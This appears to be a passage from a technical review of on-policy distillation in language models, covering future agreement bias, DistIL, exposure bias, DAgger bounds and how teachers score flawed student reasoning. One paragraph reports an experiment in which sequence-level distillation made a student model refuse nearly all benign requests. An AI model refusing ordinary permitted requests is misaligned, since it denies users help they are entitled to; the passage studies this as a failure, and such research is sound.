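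A large enough reward for correct answers can correct this. Tang and Munos give the standard formula for the optimum of a reward combined with a KL penalty, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its weighted reward. The right branch improves the chance of success by 0.75, so a reward with weight $w$ adds $0.75w$ in its favor, against a disadvantage of 4 nats. The right branch becomes the more likely one only if $w$ exceeds about 5.3 nats per unit of reward. If the objective left out later disagreement, any positive weight would be enough in this example.

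### The same bias in real models

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, call this effect future agreement bias. They prove that the sequence-level gradient at any prefix equals the token-level gradient toward an altered teacher. The altered teacher's probability for each token shrinks exponentially with the divergence that follows that token. The formula for the fork is a simple case of this result.

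They show how strong the bias can be with a binary tree, in which the student must turn left at every level to reach its goal. The teacher almost always turns left, but if the first turn is to the right, it chooses at random from then on. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere, so it already matches the teacher after a wrong first turn. For a tree of depth $L$ in which the teacher's error rate is $e^{-L}$, a single sequence-level update makes the student almost certain to take the wrong first turn, and recovery takes a number of updates exponential in $L^2$. Token-level training needs only on the order of $L \ln L$ updates. The proof uses exact gradients, so the failure is not caused by noise.

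In an experiment with a tree of depth 15, the teacher made the wrong first turn once in 10,000 attempts. That is a preference of about 9 nats for the correct turn, but the student's disagreement with the teacher after the correct turn initially totaled about 55 nats. At first, the student learned to take the wrong turn, and it corrected this only after matching the teacher further down the tree.

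A similar failure appeared in language models. Strauss and colleagues trained a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign requests. Sequence-level training led the student to refuse nearly all of the benign requests, while token-level training moved its refusal rate toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave less room for the two models' predictions to differ than helpful answers, which can be written in many ways. The result also held for a pair of Gemma 3 models. The same bias could favor answers that end too early or repeat themselves, since predictions have little room to differ there too.

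An undetected mistake followed by predictable text has the same feature. However, the refusal experiment doesn't show how often mistakes in reasoning are easier to agree on than correct steps, and that probably varies a lot by task. Strauss and colleagues also describe a case where the bias helps. If a problem has several valid solutions and the student can already continue one of them much as the teacher would, the bias steers the student toward that solution, which they confirmed on an arithmetic task.

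### A better teacher can still lower the reward

Agrawal and colleagues identify another problem, which would remain even if answers were one token long. They consider a small natural-gradient step, an idealized update that measures its size by the change in the student's probabilities instead of its parameters. With reverse KL and a step of size $\eta$, the expected reward $J$ changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_S}\big(r(y),\, s(y)\big),$$

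where $r(y)$ is an answer's reward and $s(y)$ its score. The step helps only if better answers tend to score higher among those the student currently writes. A teacher with a higher average reward does not guarantee this.

Their counterexample has three possible answers. The last column shows the effect of a step with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Reward | Student | Teacher | Score | Change in student's probability |
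|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +1.79 | +0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −2.20 | −0.064 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.26 | +0.052 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275, yet the step lowers the student's reward by about 0.019. The teacher rarely gives the mediocre answer, so the update shifts probability away from it, mostly to the bad answer because the student already gives that one often. Full convergence would still raise the student's reward to 0.325, but stopping training early would leave it lower than before.

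As a remedy, Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which replaces reverse KL with forward cross-entropy. At each student-written prefix, this loss raises the student's probability for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability. To a first approximation, a small step moves the student along a straight line toward the teacher, so the student's reward rises by $\eta$ times the difference between their rewards. In the example, the gain is 0.005. This guarantee assumes that the set of prefixes stays fixed and that the student is flexible enough to move in the teacher's direction.

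DistIL, which also includes future credit, outperformed GRPO and SDPO, a self-distillation method that uses reverse KL, when all were used to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After five hours of training on science questions, average accuracy was 76.1% for DistIL, 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better of two GRPO variants. On a coding benchmark, the figures were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. On AIME 2025, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 55.3% with DistIL, compared with 51.5% for the next-best method and 50.3% before training.

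These comparisons change both the loss and the credit assignment, so they don't show which one helped. A separate test on materials science removed only the future credit, and the student did worse and trained less steadily. This is direct evidence that future credit helps, though from only one field.

Forward losses are not reliably better either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a separate teacher model, training with forward KL collapsed after about 50 steps, and accuracy on AIME'24 fell toward zero.

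DistIL's future credit is also biased. Cross-entropy equals the forward KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, so it stays positive even where the student matches the teacher perfectly. Using cross-entropy as a penalty on earlier tokens favors prefixes after which the text is predictable to the teacher, and these can include fluent continuations of a mistake.

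### If the student could match the teacher everywhere

A strong objection to treating the missing future credit as a serious flaw is that it would not affect the final result if the student in the fork example could learn to match the teacher on both branches. The later divergences would then fall to zero, and the penalties in the formula would disappear. Under either the sequence objective or the token-level one, the student would end up taking the wrong branch 50% of the time, as often as the teacher does.

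So ignoring later tokens does not by itself make a student worse than its teacher. An undetected mistake persists only if the teacher shares it, the student lacks the capacity to match the teacher, or training stops too soon. In the fork example, the teacher shares the mistake because it takes the wrong branch half the time. In the two-step proof, the student lacks the capacity. In the binary tree, the student could match the teacher but may need an impractical number of updates.

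*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an exception that arises when a student learns from several teachers on the same question. The best compromise between the teachers' whole answers depends on how well the teachers agree on later tokens, so a token's ideal probability depends on what follows it, even for a student of unlimited capacity. This matters less when developers assign each question to a single teacher.

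Students also usually fall well short of matching the teacher perfectly. In Fu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the student trained with their main method remained about 14 points below the teacher's average of 56.0. Limited capacity or unfinished training could explain that gap, so it doesn't show that undetected mistakes were the cause. The remedy depends on whether the teacher shares the student's mistake. More training or a larger student can help if the teacher rarely makes it, but if the teacher makes the same mistake, matching the teacher more closely will preserve the error, and the correction has to come from another source.

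## Exposure bias and recovery from mistakes

The case for training a student on its own text comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that has only seen perfect driving has no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Similarly, a student trained only on a teacher's answers has no examples of recovering from its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. Training the student on its own text is meant to correct this. In theory, such training can help a great deal, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

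### How small errors compound

Plain imitation trains a learner only on situations the expert reached. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $e$ per step in those situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of $T$.

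1. Over the whole task, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most $Te$.
2. After that, its training offers no guarantee. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $Te \times T = T^2e$.

With 1,000 steps and one disagreement per 10,000 steps, the learner has at most a 10% chance of leaving the path, but the bound on extra bad steps is 100. If each disagreement spoiled only one step, the expected number of extra bad steps would be 0.1.

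*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes grow at the rate this bound gives. The same count arises if a learner must repeat a symbol by copying its own last output, and accidentally switches symbols with probability $e$ at each step. After a switch, every output is wrong until the next switch. With $e$ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner makes 4.7 mistakes on average, although it would average only one mistake per 1,000 steps if tested with correct prefixes.

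### DAgger and the price of one mistake

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, starts by training a learner to imitate an expert. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far, and the process repeats. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

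The guarantee depends on $u$, the most that a single wrong step can add to the total task loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $e$ in the situations the learner itself reaches, its extra task loss is at most $uTe$.

The proof compares a learner that hands over to the expert after $t$ steps with one that hands over a step later. The two runs differ only in who makes one decision, so the later handover adds at most $u$ times the chance of disagreement at that step. Adding up all $T$ comparisons bounds the difference between a run by the expert alone and a run by the learner alone.

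With 1,000 steps and $e$ = 0.0001, the bounds are:

| Price of one mistake, $u$ | DAgger, $uTe$ | Plain imitation, $T^2e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If a car drifts toward the edge of the road, a good driver can correct it within a few steps, so $u$ is small. But no driver can recover a car that has gone over a cliff, so one mistake ruins all the remaining steps. In that case $u$ grows in proportion to $T$ and, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

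The table also favors DAgger because it uses the same $e$ for both methods. For plain imitation, $e$ is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the learner encounters, which may be harder. If the error rate is ten times higher in the learner's situations, DAgger's bound reaches 100 at $u$ = 100.

The full theorem for DAgger doesn't transfer directly to on-policy distillation (OPD). It assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training doesn't have, and it applies to the best version of the learner found during training. DAgger also keeps all its earlier data, while the standard OPD step uses only the student's latest answers.

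Agrawal and colleagues' 2026 result for their method DistIL comes closer because it allows the student's prefixes to change with every update. Their bound on the student's shortfall still includes the answer's length multiplied by a recoverability term, which is the worst loss from one arbitrary token if the teacher then takes over. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of updates for a nearly deterministic teacher and with the fourth root for a very random one. Halving it therefore takes four times as many updates in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second. The bound also depends on how well the student's text covers what the teacher would write.

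### What the bounds mean for a final answer

A bad driver can incur a loss at every step, but a math problem has one final answer, so a wrong solution incurs a loss of 1 however long it is. This weakens the usual argument for DAgger, because even plain imitation then loses at most $Te$, not $T^2e$. DAgger's bound is still $uTe$, but $u$ is now the largest drop in the teacher's prefix value that one student token can cause, so it cannot exceed 1. If the teacher can almost always retract a mistake and finish correctly, $u$ might be 0.05, which makes DAgger's bound twenty times smaller than plain imitation's at the same error rate. If one token can ruin an answer the teacher would otherwise get right, $u$ is close to 1 and DAgger has little advantage.

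The handover argument also gives an exact formula for the difference in accuracy. Let $A_S$ and $A_T$ be the accuracies of student and teacher, and let $\Delta_T(y_t)$ be the change in the teacher's prefix value when the student writes token $y_t$. Then

$$A_S - A_T = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\Big[\sum_t \Delta_T(y_t)\Big].$$

The formula holds because the teacher's prefix value starts at its chance of solving the question and ends at 1 or 0, depending on the student's final answer. The changes in between must add up to the difference between those two values.

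The damage from a disagreement with the teacher depends on both its size and how much it lowers the chance of a correct answer, but token-level scores measure only its size. In the following invented example, the choice of opening word doesn't affect the answer, while the wrong percentage lowers the teacher's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Student's choice | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score | Effect on accuracy |
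|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the step with "So" | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | none |
| Takes the wrong percentage | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −16 points |

The penalty for the harmless word is five times larger than the penalty for the harmful mistake. The effect on accuracy is 0.16, which is the difference between the two probabilities (0.20) multiplied by the drop in prefix value (0.80). A student that is still learning may therefore spend much of its training on harmless differences in wording.

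### Scheduled sampling and its wrong target

Language-model researchers met the same problem when they trained networks only on human-written prefixes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed mixing the model's own words into those prefixes. At each position in a training sentence, the model receives either the real previous word or one it has sampled itself, chosen at random. The probability of receiving a sampled word rises during training. The target is always the next word of the original sentence.

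On an image-captioning benchmark, the method raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6, and it helped the team win a captioning competition that year. Replacing words at random, instead of with the model's own samples, gave 29.2, so added noise alone does not explain the improvement. But a model given only its own previous words throughout training scored 11.2, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning the task from such poor prefixes.

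Huszár (2015) gives a different explanation in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showing that scheduled sampling trains the model toward the wrong target after a sampled word. Suppose half of the training phrases are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If the original phrase is "Los Angeles" but the model samples "New" as the first word, the target for the second word is still "Angeles". Over many examples, "York" and "Angeles" are the target equally often after a sampled "New".

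In general, let $P_2$ be the overall distribution of second words in the data, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_{2\mid z}$ be the model's distributions for the first word and for the second word after $z$. When the model samples its own first word, the loss for the second word amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \,\|\, Q_{2\mid z})\big].$$

The target $P_2$ does not depend on $z$, so the best strategy is to ignore the prefix. In the example, a model that always trained on its own samples would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. If it trained on equal shares of real and sampled words, it would do so a quarter of the time. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well anyway because training stopped before the model reached this solution.

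On-policy distillation removes this inconsistency because the teacher computes its target from the words the student wrote. After "New", it predicts "York" regardless of the original phrase. Huszár also argued that reverse KL was the better objective for realistic text but was impractical, because a finite set of human sentences assigns zero probability to almost everything a model might write. A teacher model solves this problem because it gives every token some probability.

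But the same change makes the target consistent with the student's mistakes. In the shirt problem, scheduled sampling would have kept training the student to produce the words of the correct solution after "20% of 40", even though they no longer made sense there. An OPD teacher would predict what normally follows "20% of 40", which may well be "is 8".

### On-policy distillation in language models

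*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced GKD, which applies the DAgger approach to distillation. Developers can choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. Like the usual OPD update, GKD does not account for how a token changes the text that follows.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a teacher that solved 27.9% of them and a student that initially solved 10.2%. Training only on student-written solutions led to higher accuracy than training on a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two. Once at least a quarter of the text came from the student, accuracy generally rose as that share increased. This result is more relevant here than most on exposure bias because it measures correct answers. However, it doesn't show how often the trained student still made early mistakes,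 or whether it got better at avoiding or recovering from them.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the teacher's feedback is useful only if the student already writes adequate text, and they began with students that had trained on worked solutions. This may partly explain why training entirely on the model's own text worked for them but failed in the captioning experiment. The corrected target is another likely reason, but the models and tasks were too different to separate the two.

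### Measuring accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the imitation-learning bounds into a measurement. They compared a model with an oracle, a second model that stands in for the true distribution of text. Let $d$ be the average divergence per token on prefixes from the oracle's distribution, and let $R$ be the total divergence over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text. Then

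$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R - l\,d}{l\,d} \times 100\%.$$

If errors did not compound, $R$ would equal $l\,d$ and the excess error would be zero. For example, if the average divergence on the oracle's prefixes is 0.02 nats per token, the total over 100 tokens would be 2 nats without compounding. If the total on the model's own prefixes is 2.8 nats, the excess error is 40%.

In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model continued 20,000 Wikipedia prompts to lengths of up to 512 tokens. The excess error was 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% with somewhat more random sampling. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length, which is the theoretical worst case.

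They also explain that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, misses the problem because it is computed on prefixes that people wrote and so doesn't measure what happens after the model's own mistakes. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-token error on the oracle's prefixes, but only 0.40 with the per-token error on the model's own. A distillation loss measured only on teacher-written answers misses the problem for the same reason. OPD measures its loss on the student's own text, so it at least includes prefixes that contain the student's mistakes.

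In *MiniLLM* (2023), Gu, Dong and colleagues applied the excess-error measure to distillation from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters to a student with about 125 million. The excess error of conventionally distilled students kept growing as the text got longer. For the student trained on its own text with reverse KL, it was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. This is good evidence that on-policy training can stop a student from drifting further and further from its teacher. The result is also expected, because the training minimizes a closely related quantity.

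The same researchers found that lower divergence did not guarantee better text. Small students sometimes learned to repeat phrases because the repetition scored well with the teacher. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues sampled each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. Their update also favored short answers because, unlike the standard one, it added up the scores of later tokens, so they corrected for that bias. The table shows the effect of removing each change. Rouge-L measures overlap with reference answers, and higher scores are better.

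| Training | Rouge-L on the test set |
|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 |
| Without teacher mixing | 20.4 |
| Without length correction | 14.7 |

Divergence from the teacher still fell in the two weaker runs, although the students wrote repetitive, very short or meaningless text.

### Do models recover by themselves?

Some researchers doubt that exposure bias is a serious problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own prefixes make its continuations worse, it should write better continuations from human-written prefixes. They trained a model on Wikipedia and compared its continuations of the two kinds of prefix.

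Scores for quality and diversity improved by about 1% or less, and the gap did not clearly grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. In a separate test, the researchers generated the training data with another model, so they knew the correct probabilities exactly. The trained model's next-word predictions were at most about 3% further from those probabilities on its own prefixes. Human raters also scored the quality of text following 60-word prefixes on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.61 after human prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own.

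Tianxing He and colleagues then deliberately damaged human-written prefixes. Shuffling all the words in a prefix lowered the quality of the model's next 20 words by about 6 to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets the accumulation of errors.

These results don't necessarily contradict the ones from GPT-2. Arora and colleagues studied much longer text, added up the error over all of it, and found that the excess grew with length. Their oracle had also been fine-tuned on Wikipedia, while the GPT-2 model they tested had not, so some of the excess error may reflect a gradual drift away from Wikipedia's style. The test with known probabilities by He and colleagues avoided that problem, but they point out that their method would find no exposure bias in a model that ignores its prefix entirely.

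For reasoning, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as recovery. In one sample, the model continued a shuffled passage about an Australian air force officer with well-formed sentences about wing commanders and victories. It recovered fluency, but the test did not require those sentences to be true or to correct a claim in the prefix. A student that writes "so it cost 48" after a wrong calculation has recovered in the same sense, because its text is grammatical and consistent with the earlier text, even though the answer is still wrong.

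### The mismatch moves to the teacher

When a student trains on its own text, it sees the prefixes it will meet in use, but the teacher has to give feedback on prefixes it would not have written. DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert can act from such unfamiliar positions. A planner playing Super Mario Bros. can calculate a good move from almost any position, including one that only a poor player would reach. A language model has no comparable method. Its predictions after a flawed prefix depend on what it learned from text, and teachers reach the correct answer less often when they take over later in a failed attempt.

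Developers can reduce this mismatch by letting the teacher help write the training text. MiniLLM's 20% mixture does this throughout training. In an optional version of DAgger, the expert controls some steps at first and fewer in later rounds. But text the teacher has steered contains fewer of the mistakes the student will make on its own, so too much help brings back the original exposure bias.

The DAgger bound depends on how cost is defined. Ross and colleagues note that if the cost is simply disagreement with the expert, $u$ is never more than 1, because an expert that takes over does not disagree with itself. The bound then grows only in proportion to $T$, even if every mistake is irreversible. If the cost is a wrong answer, the bound depends on whether the teacher can still reach the right answer after a mistake.

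Most exposure-bias measurements concern the first kind of harm. In the GPT-2 experiments, the sampling method with the lowest excess error produced a passage about General Grant's arrest at the fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish". The oracle was another GPT-2 model, so its probabilities could show whether a sentence resembled a Wikipedia article but not whether the battle took place. Likewise, a low excess error in a student's mathematics would show that the student continues its own text much as the teacher would, but not that its answers are right.

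## How a teacher continues text that already contains a mistake

A capable model continuing from a flawed prefix sometimes corrects the mistake, but it usually reaches the right answer less often than it would from a fresh start. This partly supports the argument's second premise, that a teacher rates a coherent continuation of a mistake as likely. But a teacher that fails to correct a mistake may either continue it confidently or become so uncertain about what comes next that its scores carry little information. These two failures affect the student differently, though research tends to treat them as one.

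### Finishing an answer that began badly

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters can recover when given the opening of a wrong answer. For each model, the researchers picked ten wrong answers to AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each answer and sampled 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started the same problems from scratch.

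The paper calls this the "prefix dominance trap". To counter it, the researchers generated several answers in parallel and regularly added short summaries of the others' progress to each one. This cut the gap from 19.88 points to 7.81 for a model with 14 billion parameters.

However, the researchers chose these openings because the answers ended badly, not because the openings contained mistakes. Some may have contained a false statement, while others may only have used an unpromising method. Ten openings per model is also a small sample.

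Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, tried to locate the mistakes in 484 wrong answers that four models gave to hard mathematics problems. A separate model marked the first wrong commitment in each answer, such as an unjustified assumption that shaped everything after it, and any later passages that questioned that commitment. In 89% of the wrong answers, the answering model made such a commitment and never managed to revise it.

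The 484 answers exclude any in which a model made an early mistake, fixed it and reached the right answer, so that figure doesn't mean that 89% of mistakes go uncorrected. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers cut wrong answers at different points and sampled new endings. The table shows the percentage of new endings that were correct.

| Model | Cut at the mistake | Cut at a later attempt to repair it | Cut at a random point |
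|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Success was 32% to 62% lower when the mistake stayed in the prefix. But even without it, the models failed more than four times out of five, so these problems were hard for them anyway. The middle column is the most relevant to self-correction. It covers points where the model's output had already begun to cast doubt on the mistake, and the model still did worse there than when the mistake was absent.

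### A wrong attempt in the prompt

Other experiments put a complete wrong answer in the prompt and ask the model for a new one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way on problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. They told each model to check the given answer before writing its own solution. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over four sets of competition math problems.

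| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| Nemotron, 32B | 76.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |

The two strongest models lost only 2 to 3 points, while the smallest in the table lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. A teacher at the level of GPT-5 or above may therefore be much less affected by a student's mistakes than the teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters used in most distillation experiments.

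Most models did worse with a wrong draft than with no draft, even when they were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also looked only at answers in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those cases the Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On AIME 2024 it solved 28.5% of these cases, compared with 51.9% without a draft, although the two figures cover different mixes of problems.

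The wrong draft seems to influence the structure of the new solution. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so a program can measure how similar two solutions are. The models' new solutions were more similar to the wrong draft than their solutions written without a draft were, even when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. When given one wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three sets. The model also became worse at using correct drafts.

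These tests differ from distillation in two ways. The draft is a separate document that the model can set aside, while an OPD teacher has to score text that continues directly from the mistake. The tested models could also write out a check before answering, but an OPD teacher writes nothing, so it can't reason about the mistake before scoring.

### Do thinking models escape?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied mistakes in a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

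Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and more errors are likely after a history full of them. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from a long history, but not the loss from errors in it. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, were less accurate after one with errors.

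Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve tasks rather than produce the most likely continuation. Another is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models that did not reason first.

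If the second explanation is right, a distillation teacher can't benefit in the same way, because it has to score the student's flawed reasoning and so that reasoning can't be removed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a thinking model resists a mistake in an unfinished chain of thought.

### Endorsement and uncertainty

All these experiments measure whether a model reaches the right answer. This can't show why a teacher failed, because a confident teacher and an uncertain one may both reach a wrong answer, even though they would give tokens quite different scores.

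In the shirt problem, suppose the student has written "20% of 40 is 8", which uses the wrong base for the discount. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible next phrases, with token-level scores in brackets. Each phrase counts as one token.

| Next phrase | Student | Endorsing teacher | Uncertain teacher | Correcting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so it cost 48" | 0.90 | 0.96 (+0.06) | 0.34 (−0.97) | 0.30 (−1.10) |
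| "wait" | 0.02 | 0.01 (−0.69) | 0.33 (+2.80) | 0.65 (+3.48) |
| "the discount was" | 0.08 | 0.03 (−0.98) | 0.33 (+1.42) | 0.05 (−0.47) |

The endorsing teacher rewards the wrong conclusion and discourages "wait", so it trains the student to continue the error fluently. The uncertain teacher penalizes the wrong conclusion almost as heavily as the correcting teacher does, but only because the student was confident in it. It would also penalize a correct phrase to which the student gave 90% probability.

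The clearest evidence of endorsement comes from small chat models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice science questions along with a chat history in which the model appeared to have already answered wrongly. They then sampled 50 new answers to each question and measured their variety by entropy. With four options, entropy runs from 0, when the model always picks the same one, to 2, when it picks all four equally often.

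For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, average entropy fell from 0.78 with no history to 0.15 after two inserted wrong replies and 0.02 after ten. When the model answered wrongly, it repeated the inserted answer 87% of the time after two wrong replies and 94% after ten. The researchers chose the inserted answers at random from the wrong options, so the model had no particular tendency to give them beforehand. All seven small models in this test became more consistent after repeated wrong replies. However, a short answer repeated in a chat is much easier to copy than a subtle error in a derivation.

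With longer reasoning, however, a model that continues its own wrong response often reaches a different final answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each response after 75% of its tokens and had the same model write a new ending. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad science problems, the original final answer reappeared 66.0% of the time if it was correct but only 22.3% of the time if it was wrong. Across five models and four benchmarks, wrong answers reappeared less than half the time in 17 of the 20 combinations.

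Even after a long flawed prefix, a model can often still reach different conclusions. The new answer may also be wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models recover from the mistake. They suggest uncertainty about the final answer more than acceptance of it, although a model can be confident about each next token and still reach different answers on different attempts.

### Measurements on distillation teachers

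Two groups of researchers have measured how well a distillation teacher can finish a student's answer. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the teacher is the same Qwen3 model as the student, but with a reference solution in its prompt. The researchers took prefixes of various lengths from the student's correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems and had the teacher write the rest. Teacher completion accuracy, the share of these completions that were correct, fell markedly as prefixes from incorrect answers grew longer, but stayed about the same or rose for prefixes from correct answers.

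Length alone can't explain this difference, but part of it follows from the experiment's design. If the teacher takes over just before the end of an answer, whether wrong or correct, it has little room to change the result, so the two curves must eventually separate. The informative part is how early they do so. Accuracy also fell even though the teacher had a solution in its prompt.

The researchers also tracked the teacher's average entropy over all the tokens up to each point. The average was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers at first, but later became higher for incorrect ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they put the separation at about 100 tokens, and their training method ignores tokens after that point in wrong answers. The higher average is evidence that the teacher is uncertain when it continues wrong answers, rather than confident in them. But an average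 over many tokens can rise while the teacher remains confident at the few tokens that carry the mistake forward. Wrong answers may also come from harder problems, on which the teacher would be less certain anyway.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a separate 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, but did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. As the student's prefix grew longer, the teacher completed fewer problems correctly, and the highest probability it gave to any next token also fell. They call this supervision fidelity decay. The teacher was much more confident when continuing its own text, so length alone does not explain the decline.

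The curves Liu and colleagues fitted to these results put the teacher's accuracy at about 70% at the start of the student's answer and 48% after 14,000 tokens. After the student trained with OPD, the figures were 70% and 31%. They conclude that training moved the student's long answers further from text the teacher can handle. But only long answers can supply long prefixes, so if training shortened the student's successful answers, a larger share of the remaining long ones would be failures. The curve would then fall more steeply even if no individual answer had become worse.

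In contrast, the teacher that Li and colleagues tested rescued most of a weaker student's failed answers. But that teacher could always solve the problems on its own, while the teacher here often failed the AIME problems even when it started from scratch. A teacher's ability to recover from a mistake probably depends a lot on how far its skill exceeds what the problem requires.

### What an uncertain teacher teaches

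The effect of an uncertain teacher is easiest to calculate in the extreme case. Suppose it gives the same probability to each of the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary. The score then depends only on the student:

$$s_t = -\log N - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t).$$

The formula for this leftover signal gives the highest scores to the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability. This implies that the signal works against the student's existing preferences, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that it reinforces them. For example, if a student gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the teacher gives each 50%, the common token scores −0.59 and the rare one +1.61. Training would therefore make the student less certain as well. That might lower its confidence in a mistake, but it would lower its confidence in a correct step just as much.

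Real teachers are never this uncertain. A sound argument can often continue in several ways, so it may be appropriate for a teacher to spread its probability over them. The scores become uninformative only when the teacher's probabilities no longer distinguish useful continuations from useless ones.

Late scores can also be erratic rather than weak. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities varied more at several later positions, where penalties were also more extreme. A few large penalties can dominate an update, whether or not they fall on mistakes.

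### A teacher that agrees with a loop

Fu and colleagues also give the clearest example of a distillation teacher barely penalizing bad text. A 7-billion-parameter student fell into a repetition loop while solving a mathematics problem. The teacher gave the repeated tokens probabilities close to the student's, so the tokens' scores did little to discourage the loop.

In a longer example, the student had effectively reached an answer but kept writing. It repeated "wait" many times, and elsewhere it drifted into malformed text in another language. The teacher still gave many of these tokens a high probability. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the teacher also tends to write long answers with frequent checks.

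These are individual examples, so they can't show how often a teacher rates bad text highly. Yu and colleagues found that loops are not rare. But the next token in a loop can be copied directly from the prefix, while continuing a false assumption requires new text, which a teacher might rate much lower.

The evidence that distillation teachers become uncertain after a mistake is broader but indirect, because it comes from averages over whole answers. There is more direct evidence that they assign high probability to text that continues a mistake, but it comes mainly from repetition loops.

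### When the teacher favors a correction

In the best case, the teacher gives a high probability to "wait" or another word that begins a correction. The correcting teacher in the table does this, assigning a probability of 0.65. But the student writes "wait" only once in 50 attempts at this point, and sampled-token scoring can reward the word only when the student writes it.

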